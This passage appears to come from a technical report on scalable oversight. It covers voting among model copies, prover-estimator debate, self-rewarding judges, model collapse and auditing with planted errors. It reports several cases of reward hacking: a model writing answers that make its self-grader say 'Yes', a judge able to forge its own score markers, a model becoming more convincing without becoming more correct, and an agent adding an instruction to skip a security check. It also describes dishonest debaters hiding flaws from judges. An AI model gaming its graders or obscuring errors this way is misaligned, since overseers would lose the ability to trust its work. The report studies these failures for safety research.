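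Goel and colleagues also trained strong models on labels from weaker ones. Each strong model improved more on tasks where it and the weaker model had initially made less similar mistakes. All of these results are correlations, and the similarity scores come from multiple-choice tests. The researchers had no way to make a model less similar without also changing its abilities, so they could not establish that similarity causes the bias.

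### Questions that most copies get wrong

Even if each copy's mistakes are random and the average error rate is low, voting can increase errors on a few questions. Suppose a model is wrong 0.1% of the time on 98% of questions and 70% of the time on the other 2%. Its average error rate is 1.50%. A vote among three copies almost eliminates errors on the first group but raises the rate on the second to 78%, so the average rises to 1.57%. With very many copies, the average would approach 2%, because the majority would be wrong on every question in the second group.

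Disagreement among the copies is more useful here than the majority's answer. The copies disagree on 63% of the difficult questions and only 0.3% of the others. If a person answers every question on which they disagree, and is always right, the person checks about 1.5% of all questions and the error rate falls from 1.5% to 0.7%. The remaining errors are on questions where all three copies give the same wrong answer. An agent that trains on the copies' verdicts may produce more and more of these cases, as the programming agent did with the uncommon coding style.

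### Answers that are hard to count

A majority vote also requires the good answers to match. Two sound reviews of a novel, or two workable transit plans, may have little in common. Christiano gives the example of an agent that picks at random among 99 good answers and one bad one. If copies of the agent choose different good answers and can't agree on one, there may be no way to tell which answer is bad, and the error rate can't fall below 1%.

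In a task with many steps, three copies may each propose a good first step that belongs to a different plan. Once the system takes one of these steps, it depends on the copy that understands that plan. If this copy fails later, the other two may not know how to continue. Christiano therefore requires the copies to develop a common plan that any of them could continue. He also assumes that they have roughly equal abilities, because a bad copy that is much more capable than the others could persuade them to accept a subtly harmful proposal.

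When answers differ in wording and content, someone has to judge which ones count as the same, and that judgment can also be wrong. John von Neumann studied a similar problem in computers whose vote-counting parts fail at random. Evans and Schulman (2003) give the formula for a three-way vote. If each input is wrong 10% of the time and the part that counts the votes reverses the result 5% of the time, the vote is wrong 7.5% of the time, compared with 2.8% for a perfect count. If that part fails at least one time in six, the vote is less reliable than a single input whenever each input is right more than half the time.

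### Following one branch of an argument

Voting multiplies the checking. With ten subquestions at each of five levels, an answer depends on 100,000 of the simplest claims, and three copies make 300,000. Debate is meant to avoid most of this work. In the version that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, one AI system defends an answer by dividing it into subclaims, and an opponent picks the subclaim it considers wrong. The first system then divides that subclaim, and after five choices a person judges only one simple claim. Critiques of critiques also add levels, but the person at the last level still has to answer the original question.

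*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work for a large change to a program. The opponent claims that a function returns a wrong value. The defender goes through the function step by step, and the opponent objects to one call to a software library. The defender cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the program uses a different version. The judge can check the version number without understanding the rest of the change.

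This saves work only if the opponent can find the faulty branch. The original theory assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who could always find it. In 2020, Beth Barnes, Christiano and others reported that when people debated physics questions, a dishonest debater could construct a long argument containing a mistake that neither debater could locate. The researchers called this the obfuscated-arguments problem and could construct such an argument for every physics question they were studying.

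Such an argument can easily arise. Suppose F is false, and A is a statement that neither debater can settle. To defend F, the dishonest debater claims that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. The debater can then defend each claim in a similar way with another unsettled statement. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims and only one is false, so an opponent who picks a claim at random finds the mistake about once in a thousand debates.

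A judge might distrust such an artificial argument, but the physics arguments looked much like honest ones. An honest argument can also be long, and a dishonest opponent can respond, "One of these steps is wrong, but I don't know which." Whether the argument is honest or not, almost any step the judge checks turns out to be right. Amplification has the same weakness, because a person may split a question into subquestions that look reasonable but the model can't answer. The final answer is then wrong, and finding out why could require checking the whole tree of subquestions.

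### Asking the opponent for probabilities

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol, the opponent estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true instead of having to find the false one. They call this opponent the estimator and the other system the prover.

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the true answer is yes.
2. The prover divides the question into subclaims. It also says whether the estimator's last probability was too high, too low or about right.
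3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another. If these imply a different probability for the original question, the prover gains when it named the right direction and loses when it named the wrong one.
4. The prover picks a subclaim, and the process repeats. At the last level, a human judgment takes the place of the estimator's probabilities.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither system can tell which one. The estimator can report that exactly one is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will most likely pick a true subclaim, for which the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover does the same at the next level, the estimate there is off by only one point. Since the prover's reward depends on the size of the estimator's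 error, the prover gets very little reward for hiding a mistake that it can't find.

A dishonest estimator could try the same tactic against a true argument. If a claim needs ten true subclaims, the estimator can deny the claim and still give each subclaim a 90% chance. The honest prover would find no large error in any single estimate. To rule this out, the protocol requires stability, which limits how much small errors in the subclaims can affect the claim above them. If each subanswer is wrong with probability at most ε, the answer must be wrong with probability at most ρε, however the mistakes are related, where ρ is the worst-case error multiplier for one level.

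In one of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' examples, two thirds of the published studies find that a drug works. A quarter of these favorable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority. If a quarter of them, chosen at random each time, were wrong, each would be wrong 25% of the time and the majority would be lost every time, so ρ is 4. The table applies the definition of ρ to three smaller cases.

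| Rule for combining subanswers | ρ | Worst-case error if each subanswer has a 1% error rate | Error if mistakes are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten must be right | 10 | 10% | 9.6% |
| Majority of nine studies, where six support the claim | 3 | 3% | 0.14% |
| Majority of three copies, all of them normally right | 1.5 | 1.5% | 0.03% |

Independence barely changes the error in the first case but reduces it fiftyfold in the last. A vote among three copies does worst when exactly two copies always fail together, with each of the three possible pairs failing 0.5% of the time. Under this definition, ρ can't be below 1 if the subanswers matter at all, because they could all fail on the same occasions. Stability therefore limits how fast errors grow but doesn't guarantee that they shrink.

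The size of ρ also determines how much training the protocol needs. In an ordinary debate with q subclaims at each of d levels, an opponent who can only guess needs about q^d debates to find one mistake. Prover-estimator debate needs on the order of ρ^d debates before training gets a useful signal. For the nine studies and five levels, these numbers are 59,049 and 243. If every subclaim has to be right, ρ equals q and prover-estimator debate needs about as many debates as ordinary debate. The estimator also needs more computation than the prover, and the proven bound on its computation contains a factor of 2^(3q), which is 64 for two subclaims and about 134 million for nine.

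### What the guarantee requires

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can secure a known minimum reward if it can answer every subclaim and divides the question in a stable way. They also prove that for any dishonest prover, some estimator keeps its average reward below that minimum, even if the prover's arguments are unstable or obfuscated. If no stable division exists, the protocol is therefore more likely to reject a true answer than to reward a false one. With suitable training, the prover's answers are right with probability above 1 − 5ε, which is 95% for ε = 1%. But for ρ = 3 and five levels, this requires that each of the two conditions on the honest prover fail on at most about one question in 73,000.

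The proof shows that a good estimator exists but doesn't show that training will find one. The procedure that constructs the estimator needs the true answers at every step, so nobody could run it on questions whose answers are unknown. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which the researchers fixed by changing the definition of stability.

Barnes objected to the first version in a discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025). She was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive schemes. The problem she had raised in 2020 was how to accept honest arguments that look like obfuscated ones, since one can always stay safe by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. She didn't think the protocol solved her original examples. She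 also noted that it excluded arguments in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be right. The revised definition allows these arguments, but with a penalty of q^d.

In the same discussion, Irving explained that the prover and the estimator must have similar knowledge and abilities. A much stronger prover could work through an argument that the estimator can't follow. He also agreed that systematic bias in human judgments could break the scheme, because the protocol ultimately depends on the human judgment at the last level. In May 2025, a month before the protocol appeared, the UK AI Security Institute's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* listed good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things a safety argument for debate would need.

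Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, used this protocol to train language models with between one and eight billion parameters on questions about long reading passages. Stronger commercial models judged the simplest claims. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, with no clear upward trend. The provers' average reward remained near or below zero, and their subclaims were often barely relevant to the claim they were supposed to support. In a sample debate, the estimator gave probabilities close to 50% at every level, even though it could read the passage.

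Guan and Hou attribute this mainly to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, rather than to scale. Their experiments don't establish this explanation, because the largest model had only eight billion parameters and the debates were shallow. Guan and Hou don't regard the results as a refutation of the protocol, and they didn't measure obfuscation. They suggest training the estimator on clean subclaims until its probabilities are reliable before testing the pair on arguments with deliberately hidden flaws.

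## Training an evaluator on its own scores

In prover-estimator debate, a human still judges the last subclaim. Other methods use no outside labels in the training reward. A language model scores its own work, trains on the scores, and then scores its new work. These loops are inexpensive to run, and several have improved models for a few rounds. But a model can become more consistent with itself without becoming more accurate.

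TD learning has the same problem in a simpler form. Suppose an agent alternates forever between two states, A and B, gaining 1 when it leaves A and losing 1 when it leaves B, without discounting. The Bellman equation requires V(A) = 1 + V(B) and V(B) = −1 + V(A). Values of 1 and 0 satisfy it, but so do 101 and 100. Every TD error is zero in both cases, so further training would change neither pair. If the agent eventually reached a final state, whose value is 0 by definition, only one solution would remain. A discount would also leave only one solution, because adding the same amount to both estimates would raise their targets by less, creating an error that training can reduce.

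The rewards at least determine that A is worth 1 more than B, which is enough for choosing actions. A judge that grades itself has no such rewards. If it overrates long answers, a copy that checks its verdicts will tend to agree with them. Any bias the two share is as undetermined as the constant in the example. A bias that raises every score equally is harmless if training only compares answers, but a preference for long answers can change which answer wins.

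Self-grading can still help, because a model's first attempt is often not its best. Choosing among several attempts and averaging several scores gives a better training target than a single attempt. Once the model has learned to produce its best answers on the first try, it stops improving this way.

### Gains that level off

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on Meta's language model Llama 2 70B. They first trained it on 3,200 answers written by people and 1,630 examples of judging that agreed with human rankings. In each of two further rounds, the model wrote four answers to every prompt and scored each one three times on a five-point scale. They then trained it to prefer the answer with the highest average score over the one with the lowest.

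| Model | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, human data only | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| Round 2 | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| Round 3 | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

Without the judging examples, the model's rankings matched human rankings only 65.1% of the time. Human data improved the judge by 13.6 points, and two rounds of self-grading added 3.0. The answers also more than doubled in length, which may explain some of the extra wins, because GPT-4 picked the winners and language-model judges tend to favor long answers. Mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve. The loop also had some outside help, since another model, Claude 2, compared successive checkpoints to decide when to stop each round. Yuan and colleagues expected the gains to level off in realistic settings.

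*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) presents a method meant to delay this by training the judge as well. The same model writes answers, judges them and, as a "meta-judge", decides which of two judgments of an answer is better. When several answers have nearly the same score, the method favors the shortest. Starting from an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the method gained 2.4, 4.8, 2.8 and 4.0 points in four rounds on a test that corrects for answer length. Ordinary self-rewarding with the same preference for short answers gained 1.5, 3.5, 4.5 and 0.6 points.

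The meta-judge soon became biased. After one round of training, it preferred whichever of two judgments gave the higher score 98% of the time, up from 63%. After two rounds, the judge's average score had risen from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. This resembles the harmless uniform shift described above, but because the scale ends at 5, good and mediocre answers become hard to tell apart as scores approach the top. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds, and its improved agreement with human rankings did not last through the later rounds.

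In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), a third round of training worsened results for both the proposed method and a self-judging baseline. With one Llama model, the baseline's win rate fell from about 22% to between 17% and 20%, depending on the measure. The researchers suspected that reusing the same prompts in every round contributed to the drop.

Longer training can make accuracy collapse. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026), a model learned to reason by grading its own solutions. Accuracy rose at first, then dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write solutions that made it answer "Yes" when asked to evaluate them, and its reasoning became formulaic and detached from the task. Giving the evaluator the true answers on 10% of the prompts, or even 1%, prevented the collapse, just as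 a small share of labels had a large effect on the judge of login code earlier.

### What the self-rewarding theorem guarantees

The theorem by Fu and colleagues concerns models that use an answer's log-probability as its reward. The theorem's κ, the average inverse probability of the top answer, can be very large for long answers. If a model gives its preferred next token a probability of 90% at each of 100 steps, the whole answer has a probability of about 1 in 38,000.

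A single round of training may not be enough for such a model. Fu and colleagues prove that, on the hardest problems, the share of questions on which the top answer still has a probability of 50% or less is at least of the order of √(κ(0)/n), where n is the number of samples per round. They choose 50% because a model that picks the most likely token at each step can miss its own top answer if that answer's probability is 50% or less. Suppose two answers start with "yes" and have a probability of 30% each, while a single answer that starts with "no" has 40%. The model starts with "yes", which has a total probability of 60%, and ends up with a 30% answer instead of the 40% one.

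For T rounds, the theorem assumes that the model can represent the exact solution of the training problem. It also assumes that the probability of the top answer never falls below some c > 0, on any question in any round, and that its log-probability always exceeds the runner-up's by at least some margin m. With a suitable training strength, the share of questions on which the top answer has a probability of at most 1 − δ is then bounded, up to constants and logarithmic factors, by

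1/(mδ√n) × [1/√c + √κ(0) / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

The second term in the brackets contains the effect of the starting model, and it shrinks geometrically with T. But c also covers the starting model, so by these definitions κ(0) can't exceed 1/c. The second term is therefore never larger than the first, and extra rounds can at most halve the bound. For example, if n = 10,000 and the top answer's probability starts at 1% on every question and never falls lower, the sum in the brackets is 20 after one round, 13 after two and 10.9 after three, and never falls below 10. Increasing n lowers the bound much further than adding rounds does.

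The bound does not depend on whether answers are correct. For example, a model might answer a question correctly 60% of the time, in six wordings with a probability of 10% each, and give a wrong answer in a single wording the other 40% of the time. The wrong answer is then the most probable single response, so it gets the highest reward. An exact update on this reward raises every response's probability to some power above 1 and rescales them to sum to 1. If the power is 2, the wrong answer's share rises from 40% to 73% after one round and 98% after two. The model becomes more confident, as the theorem predicts, while the right answer nearly disappears. Counting final answers regardless of wording would have favored the right one.

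Fu and colleagues cite evidence that log-probability rewards can outperform trained reward models on reasoning problems. This is plausible where a model's most confident answers are usually correct. But log-probability falls with every added token, so these rewards tend to favor short answers, unlike the judgments in Yuan and colleagues' experiments, where the model's answers grew longer each round.

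### A judge that checks its own reasoning

Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *RECURSE*, apply self-grading to the judge alone. Their judge reads an answer and a list of criteria, such as whether a medical reply asks for missing information. Each training step works as follows:

1. The judge evaluates the same answer eight times, each time writing out its reasoning and a YES or NO for every criterion.
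2. A checker, which is a copy of the judge with the same weights, reads each evaluation and scores it from 0 to 4.
3. Training makes evaluations that score above the average of the eight more likely, and those below it less likely.
4. The checker receives the judge's new weights.

Adding a point to all eight scores would change nothing, so the judge gains no advantage from being uniformly lenient. But if all eight receive a 4, the judge learns nothing from them.

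In an earlier design the checker also answered YES or NO, once for each of the judge's verdicts, and the reward was the share of YES answers. Because both roles used the same weights and the same format, training the judge to say YES more often also made the checker say YES more often. Liu and colleagues describe the checker's score as

S = aU + bB + noise

where U is the quality of the reasoning, B is the tendency to say YES, and a and b measure how much each contributes. A shared format makes b large, so the judge can raise its reward through B alone. A single score from 0 to 4 weakens this connection. The table shows how the two formats changed over steps 10 to 100.

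| Checker's output | Judge's share of YES | Reward (0 to 1) | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES or NO for each criterion | 73.0% → 79.1% | 0.47 → 0.70 | 72.9% → 73.0% |
| One score from 0 to 4 | 70.7% → 69.5% | 0.48 → 0.66 | 72.4% → 78.7% |

The reward rose in both cases, so someone watching only the reward might have preferred the first design. Liu and colleagues also had to reject any evaluation containing the markers that surround the checker's score, because the judge could otherwise have used them to give itself a 4.

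They trained three models with the second design. The next table compares each model before training with the checkpoint they kept. The hard criteria come from 100 prompts whose labels people had verified, and the other columns are separate tests.

| Model | Hard criteria | Medical replies | Choosing the better of two answers | Professional tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 60.8% → 73.7% | 82.5% → 85.9% | 76.0% → 79.1% | 73.1% → 74.7% |
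| Qwen3.6-27B | 73.1% → 77.0% | 85.5% → 86.6% | 78.6% → 80.6% | 74.9% → 76.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 55.9% → 61.1% | 82.8% → 86.5% | 74.9% → 76.6% | 73.1% → 74.0% |

The nine-billion-parameter Qwen model gained the most, 12.9 points, but Liu and colleagues used the hard criteria to choose the checkpoint, so the gains in that column may overstate the method's benefit. On the separate tests, the three models gained between 0.9 and 3.7 points. Training the 27-billion-parameter model on data labeled by the improved judge raised its score on difficult science questions from 80.9% to 81.5%, while labels from the untrained judge lowered it to 79.0%.

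### Stopping before the checker gets worse

The gains did not last if training continued. The table gives results for the nine-billion-parameter model. Its last row applies the stopping measure explained below to the table's rounded figures.

| | Start | Step 130 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the hard criteria | 60.8% | 73.7% | 75.9% |
| Accuracy on all criteria for the same prompts | 92.1% | 95.3% | 89.7% |
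| Accuracy on medical replies | 82.5% | 85.9% | 82.9% |
| Correlation with human ratings of summaries | 0.422 | 0.441 | 0.345 |
| Checker's average error, on the 0–4 scale | 1.64 | 1.03 | 1.32 |
| Stopping measure | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

After step 130, the judge kept improving on the hard criteria but got worse at almost everything else, and the checker became less accurate. Liu and colleagues found that checkers from late in training gave mediocre evaluations scores of 3 or 4, sometimes invented quotations to justify a high score, and occasionally reasoned for so long that they ran out of space before giving a score.

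Their stopping measure, Pairwise Advantage Validity (PAV), combines the accuracy of the two roles. Let A be the judge's accuracy and e the checker's average error as a fraction of the scale, so an error of 1.03 points gives e = 0.26. Training depends on the difference between two of the checker's scores, and since each can be off by e on average, the difference can be off by up to 2e. The checker's error therefore counts double:

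V = [A + 2(1 − e)] / 3

Stopping where V peaked left the judge within an average of 1.2 points of the best checkpoint's score on each of the four separate tests. Stopping where accuracy on the hard criteria peaked, at step 180, would have left it 5.4 points short. But with Gemma both rules gave the same checkpoint, so the evidence that PAV works better than accuracy alone comes from a single training run. There is also considerable statistical uncertainty, since the 95% interval for V at step 130 runs from 0.69 to 0.80, which includes the value at step 200.

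PAV can also give the same value for a checker that ranks evaluations perfectly and one that is useless. Suppose half the judge's evaluations deserve a 3 and the other half deserve a 1. One checker overrates each by a point, giving 4 and 2, and another gives everything a 2. Both are always off by one point, so both have e = 0.25. Training with the first would work perfectly, because the differences between its scores are right, but the second would teach the judge nothing. Measuring how often each checker correctly ranks two evaluations of the same answer would distinguish them.

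PAV needs human-verified labels, which give this loop an outside check. PAV uses them to decide when to stop training, but they never enter the reward and can't correct the judge while it is training.

### Why the current checker beat a frozen one

Updating the checker at every step seems to contradict the earlier finding that a delayed copy can stabilize Q-learning. Liu and colleagues compared three checkers for the nine-billion-parameter judge. Each table cell gives the result at the best checkpoint and at the end of training.

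| Test | Copy updated at every step | Original model, never updated | Separate 27-billion-parameter model, never updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard criteria | 73.7%, 75.9% | 62.7%, 61.3% | 73.1%, 72.4% |
| Medical replies | 85.9%, 82.9% | 85.0%, 76.0% | 79.8%, 79.7% |
| Better of two answers | 79.1%, 77.8% | 76.5%, 77.8% | 79.9%, 79.4% |
| Summaries (correlation) | 0.441, 0.345 | 0.442, 0.454 | 0.471, 0.459 |

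A checker that never changes differs from a target network, which is refreshed at intervals during training. Q-learning would also fail if its target network were never refreshed. In the three-state chain at the start of the report, if the copy stayed at its initial estimates of 0, the estimate for state C would still be learned from the real reward, but the estimates for A and B would stay at 0. Similarly, if the checker is always the original model, the judge can learn from it only the distinctions that the original model can already make. An updated checker gains new ones as the judge improves.

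Frequent updates are also less dangerous here than in Q-learning. In the two-state example, each update raised the target, which raised the next estimate, so the estimates grew without limit. RecurSE's scores stay between 0 and 4, and only the differences among eight evaluations matter, so a general rise in scores can't compound in the same way. A selective bias can still compound, and with updates at every step, it affects the checker's very next scores. This may have contributed to the late decline.

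Keeping the checker fixed did not prevent exploitation. With the original model as checker, accuracy on medical replies fell from 82.5% before training to 76.0% at the end. The agent in the earlier Atari experiment also exploited a frozen reward model. The updated copy clearly did better than a fixed checker of the same size. A larger fixed checker gave much steadier results and beat the updated copy on two of the four measures, but it did worse than no training on medical replies. The experiments don't include a copy refreshed every 10 or 50 steps, which would be the closest equivalent of a target network.

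### Model collapse and accumulated data

A related problem occurs when models learn from text or images produced by earlier models. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained each generation on the output of the one before. The models lost rare cases first and eventually most of their variety. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that new data is usually added to old data instead of replacing it. They proved that for linear regression, the error stays below a fixed limit over any number of rounds if the training set keeps the original real data and all later synthetic data.

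A small calculation shows why keeping the data helps. Suppose a judge estimates the average quality of a certain kind of answer from 100 human ratings with a standard deviation of 1, so its typical error is 0.1. In each later round, the latest judge produces ratings that vary just as much around its own estimate. A new judge then trains on 100 of these ratings, on 90 of them plus 10 new human ratings, or on all the ratings so far. The typical errors in each case are below.

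| Round | Latest ratings only | 10% new human ratings | All earlier ratings kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

In the earlier recursion, L is 1 when new data replace the old, so random errors add up. With 10% new human ratings, L is 0.9 and old errors fade. If all the old data are kept, L is still 1, but each new batch is a smaller share of the total and moves the estimate less. The squared error then never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times its initial value, and the same factor appears in the bound by Gerstgrasser and colleagues.

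Keeping old data works less well against a consistent bias. Suppose every judge's ratings are 0.1 higher than its own estimate, a leniency like the meta-judge's. After 100 rounds, the estimate is 9.9 too high if it uses only the latest ratings and 0.42 too high if it uses all ratings so far. When all ratings are kept, the error grows ever more slowly but has no upper limit. With 10% new human ratings, the error levels off at 0.9, which is still larger than the error that keeping old data would give over a few hundred rounds.

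Later work has found limits to what a bounded error guarantees. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) shows that in regression, even a small fixed share of synthetic data can prevent larger training sets from improving a model. Fu and colleagues' theorem protects against a model having too little confidence in its answers, which is a different failure from the model collapse they present it as a safeguard against. Their κ reaches its best value of 1 when a model gives only one answer to each question, which would be an extreme case of the loss of variety that Shumailov and colleagues describe.

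Some mistakes also persist after a return to clean data. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on agents that rewrite their own instructions between rounds. Contaminated test tasks led one agent to add an instruction to skip a security check on encrypted connections. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on clean tests. A program that skips the check usually works just as well, so clean tests can remove the instruction only if some of them penalize skipping the check.

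## Testing whether errors are growing

The agents that learned to skip a security check still wrote working programs, so ordinary tests did not expose them. To find out whether a loop's errors are growing, an auditor needs enough correct answers from outside the loop to measure how much error passes from one level to the next.

### What a low training error leaves out

A low training error does not prove that estimates are accurate. For a value function, the training error available is usually the Bellman error, which can be small even when every estimate is too high. At γ = 0.99, if every estimate is 1 too high, the Bellman error is only 0.01. If each estimate is instead 1 too high or 1 too low at random, the Bellman error averages 1, although the estimates are no less accurate.

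Gaps in the data can hide errors of any size. In an example from *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, the data contain a single transition between two states whose true values are both 0. With γ = 0.99, estimates of 99 for the first state and 100 for the second satisfy the Bellman equation exactly, since 0.99 × 100 = 99.

The same paper tests two methods on simulated robots. One minimizes the Bellman error directly, as Baird's residual-gradient method does. The other fits its estimates to targets computed by a delayed copy of itself. The training data came from an expert policy with varying amounts of random noise in its actions, and the researchers found the true values by running the expert in the simulator. These are the results for HalfCheetah, with value error given as a share of the average true value.

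| Noise in the data | Direct method: squared Bellman error | Direct method: value error | Delayed copy: squared Bellman error | Delayed copy: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 3% | 39 | 3% |
| 0.1 | 2.02 | 36% | 1,376 | 13% |
| 0.3 | 0.34 | 49% | 1,219 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 50% | 144 | 25% |

Between noise levels of 0.1 and 0.5, the direct method's Bellman error fell by more than 95% while its value error rose. But with on-policy data, the two errors were strongly correlated for any one method, so a sudden rise in Bellman error during a training run is a warning that value error may be rising too. A low Bellman error doesn't establish that the estimates are accurate, though, and comparing Bellman errors can't show which of two methods is more accurate.

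### Agreement with a flawed assistant

The nearest equivalent for a judge is how often it agrees with the assistant that helped to train it. If the assistant gives the right yes-or-no verdict 90% of the time and the judge agrees with it 98% of the time, the judge's accuracy is between 88% and 92%. If they always agreed, the judge's accuracy would also be 90%.

The gap can be far larger when a model trains to win the judge's approval. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a Qwen model with four billion parameters answer school mathematics problems and train on its own verdicts. A set of reference answers stayed hidden from both the judge and the training process. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed near 20%. The difference between the two follows from the definitions:

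pass rate − accuracy = (share wrong × rate of accepting wrong answers) − (share right × rate of rejecting right answers)

The gap therefore can't exceed the share of wrong answers. Zhou had kept accuracy low on purpose by using an answer format that suppressed reasoning. When the model could reason step by step, it started out 84% accurate and the gap was about 9 points.

A panel of three models from different companies still passed 55% of the wrong answers, even though all three had to accept an answer for it to pass. Having the judge commit to its own answer before using the one under review cut its acceptance of wrong answers from 72% to 1.2%. A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself. So if a judge accepts wrong answers more often than it gets those problems wrong, the answers it is shown must be influencing it. An auditor can check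 this on any set of problems with known answers.

The same reasoning applies to the auditor's own grader. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) shows that an audit misstates the true gain by λ times the growth in the training judge's bias, where λ is the fraction of that bias the grader shares. If answers gain 10 points by exploiting the judge's bias toward long answers, and the grader shares half of that bias, the audit will include 5 points of false improvement. New test questions don't remove this error. Removing it requires a grader whose mistakes are unrelated to the judge's, such as a program that tests code by running it.

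### Answers from outside the loop

For a value function, the outside answer is a Monte Carlo return. The auditor runs the policy from a sample of states and subtracts each discounted return from the value estimate for its starting state. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, stopping after about 690 steps lowers the measured return by at most 0.1. The average gap shows whether the estimates are too high overall. Squaring the gaps would also count the randomness of the returns as error. To avoid this, the auditor can run the policy twice independently from each state and multiply the two gaps. On average, the product equals the squared value error, because the noise in the two runs is independent.

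The simplest way to test a judge is on a set of tasks with known answers, like Zhou's. Where no such set exists, experts can provide the answers. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a design called sandwiching, in which the model is more capable than the non-experts but less capable than the experts. The non-experts try to get the best results they can from the model, without expert help, until they trust those results. The experts check the results only at the end.

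Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Participants chatted with an unreliable assistant while answering exam questions, or questions about stories too long to read in the five minutes allowed. They answered 100 questions in each condition, while the model alone answered the full question sets.

| Correct answers | Exam questions | Timed reading |
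|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Weighted vote of four assisted people | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

The model's help closed 55% of the gap between unaided people and experts on the exam questions and 63% on the reading. But when the group's vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time on the exams and 88% on the reading. The conditions were also easier than in real oversight. Published answer keys replaced the experts, and participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn when to trust the model. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the design to a more open-ended task, in which non-experts guide a model that writes software requirements.

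People can add less to the work of newer models. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, collected answers from more than 420 people to questions on which GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, was right far more often than they were. On the questions where the model was least confident, people were right 28.4% of the time alone and 38.3% of the time when they saw the model's two likeliest answers with explanations, barely above the model's own 37.7%. They improved by 17.4 points where the model was right, but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, which was not statistically significant. An auditor should report these two improvements separately, because a better assistant can raise overall accuracy even if people never catch a mistake.

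### Planting errors on purpose

Even when nobody knows the full answer, an auditor can insert a known mistake and see who finds it. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI paid programmers to put subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to describe each one. The programmers also tried to write bugs that a critic model would miss in at least one of three attempts. Raters who had the descriptions then scored critiques of the code. A model trained to write critiques caught many more of these bugs than paid reviewers, who typically spent 50 minutes on each example.

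McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a person had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second person who read the critique substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly poor ratings in 6% of cases. The comparison is uneven because the 24% covers only answers the critic had objected to, but it suggests that human labels need auditing too.

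Later tests show what can go wrong with planted errors:

- **They can be too easy.** For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), the first 100 errors planted in psychology papers were so basic that models found them immediately. Harder ones required deleting information, such as how the main measure was calculated. In *FLAWS* (2025), which has 713 errors in machine-learning papers, the best model identified only 39.1%, even with ten guesses per paper.
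- **A judge can score well by objecting to everything.** *EngTrace* (2025) therefore shows each judge the altered step and the original separately, and counts a catch only if the judge flags the altered one alone. Four judges caught at most about a third of 60 conceptual errors.
- **The order of presentation matters.** Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, ask models to choose between a sound experiment and a version with one planted flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in about 66% of single comparisons, but it chose correctly in both orders for only 43% of the pairs. Opus 5 managed 77.9%. Human reviewers judged about 86% of the pairs valid, so some apparent mistakes may be faulty questions.
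- **Repeated runs are not new evidence.** In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a model found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. Its three runs on each case always agreed, so there were only 24 independent results, and the 95% interval ran from 80% to 99%.

Suppose a judge catches 80% of planted errors and also finds 40 natural ones. This suggests about 50 natural errors in total, but only if natural errors are as easy to find as planted ones. The evidence on that is mixed. McAleese and colleagues found planted bugs harder to spot than natural ones, although a person had already caught the natural bugs they used. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) found that every review system it tested did worse on real mistakes than on planted contradictions.

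### Estimating the multiplier

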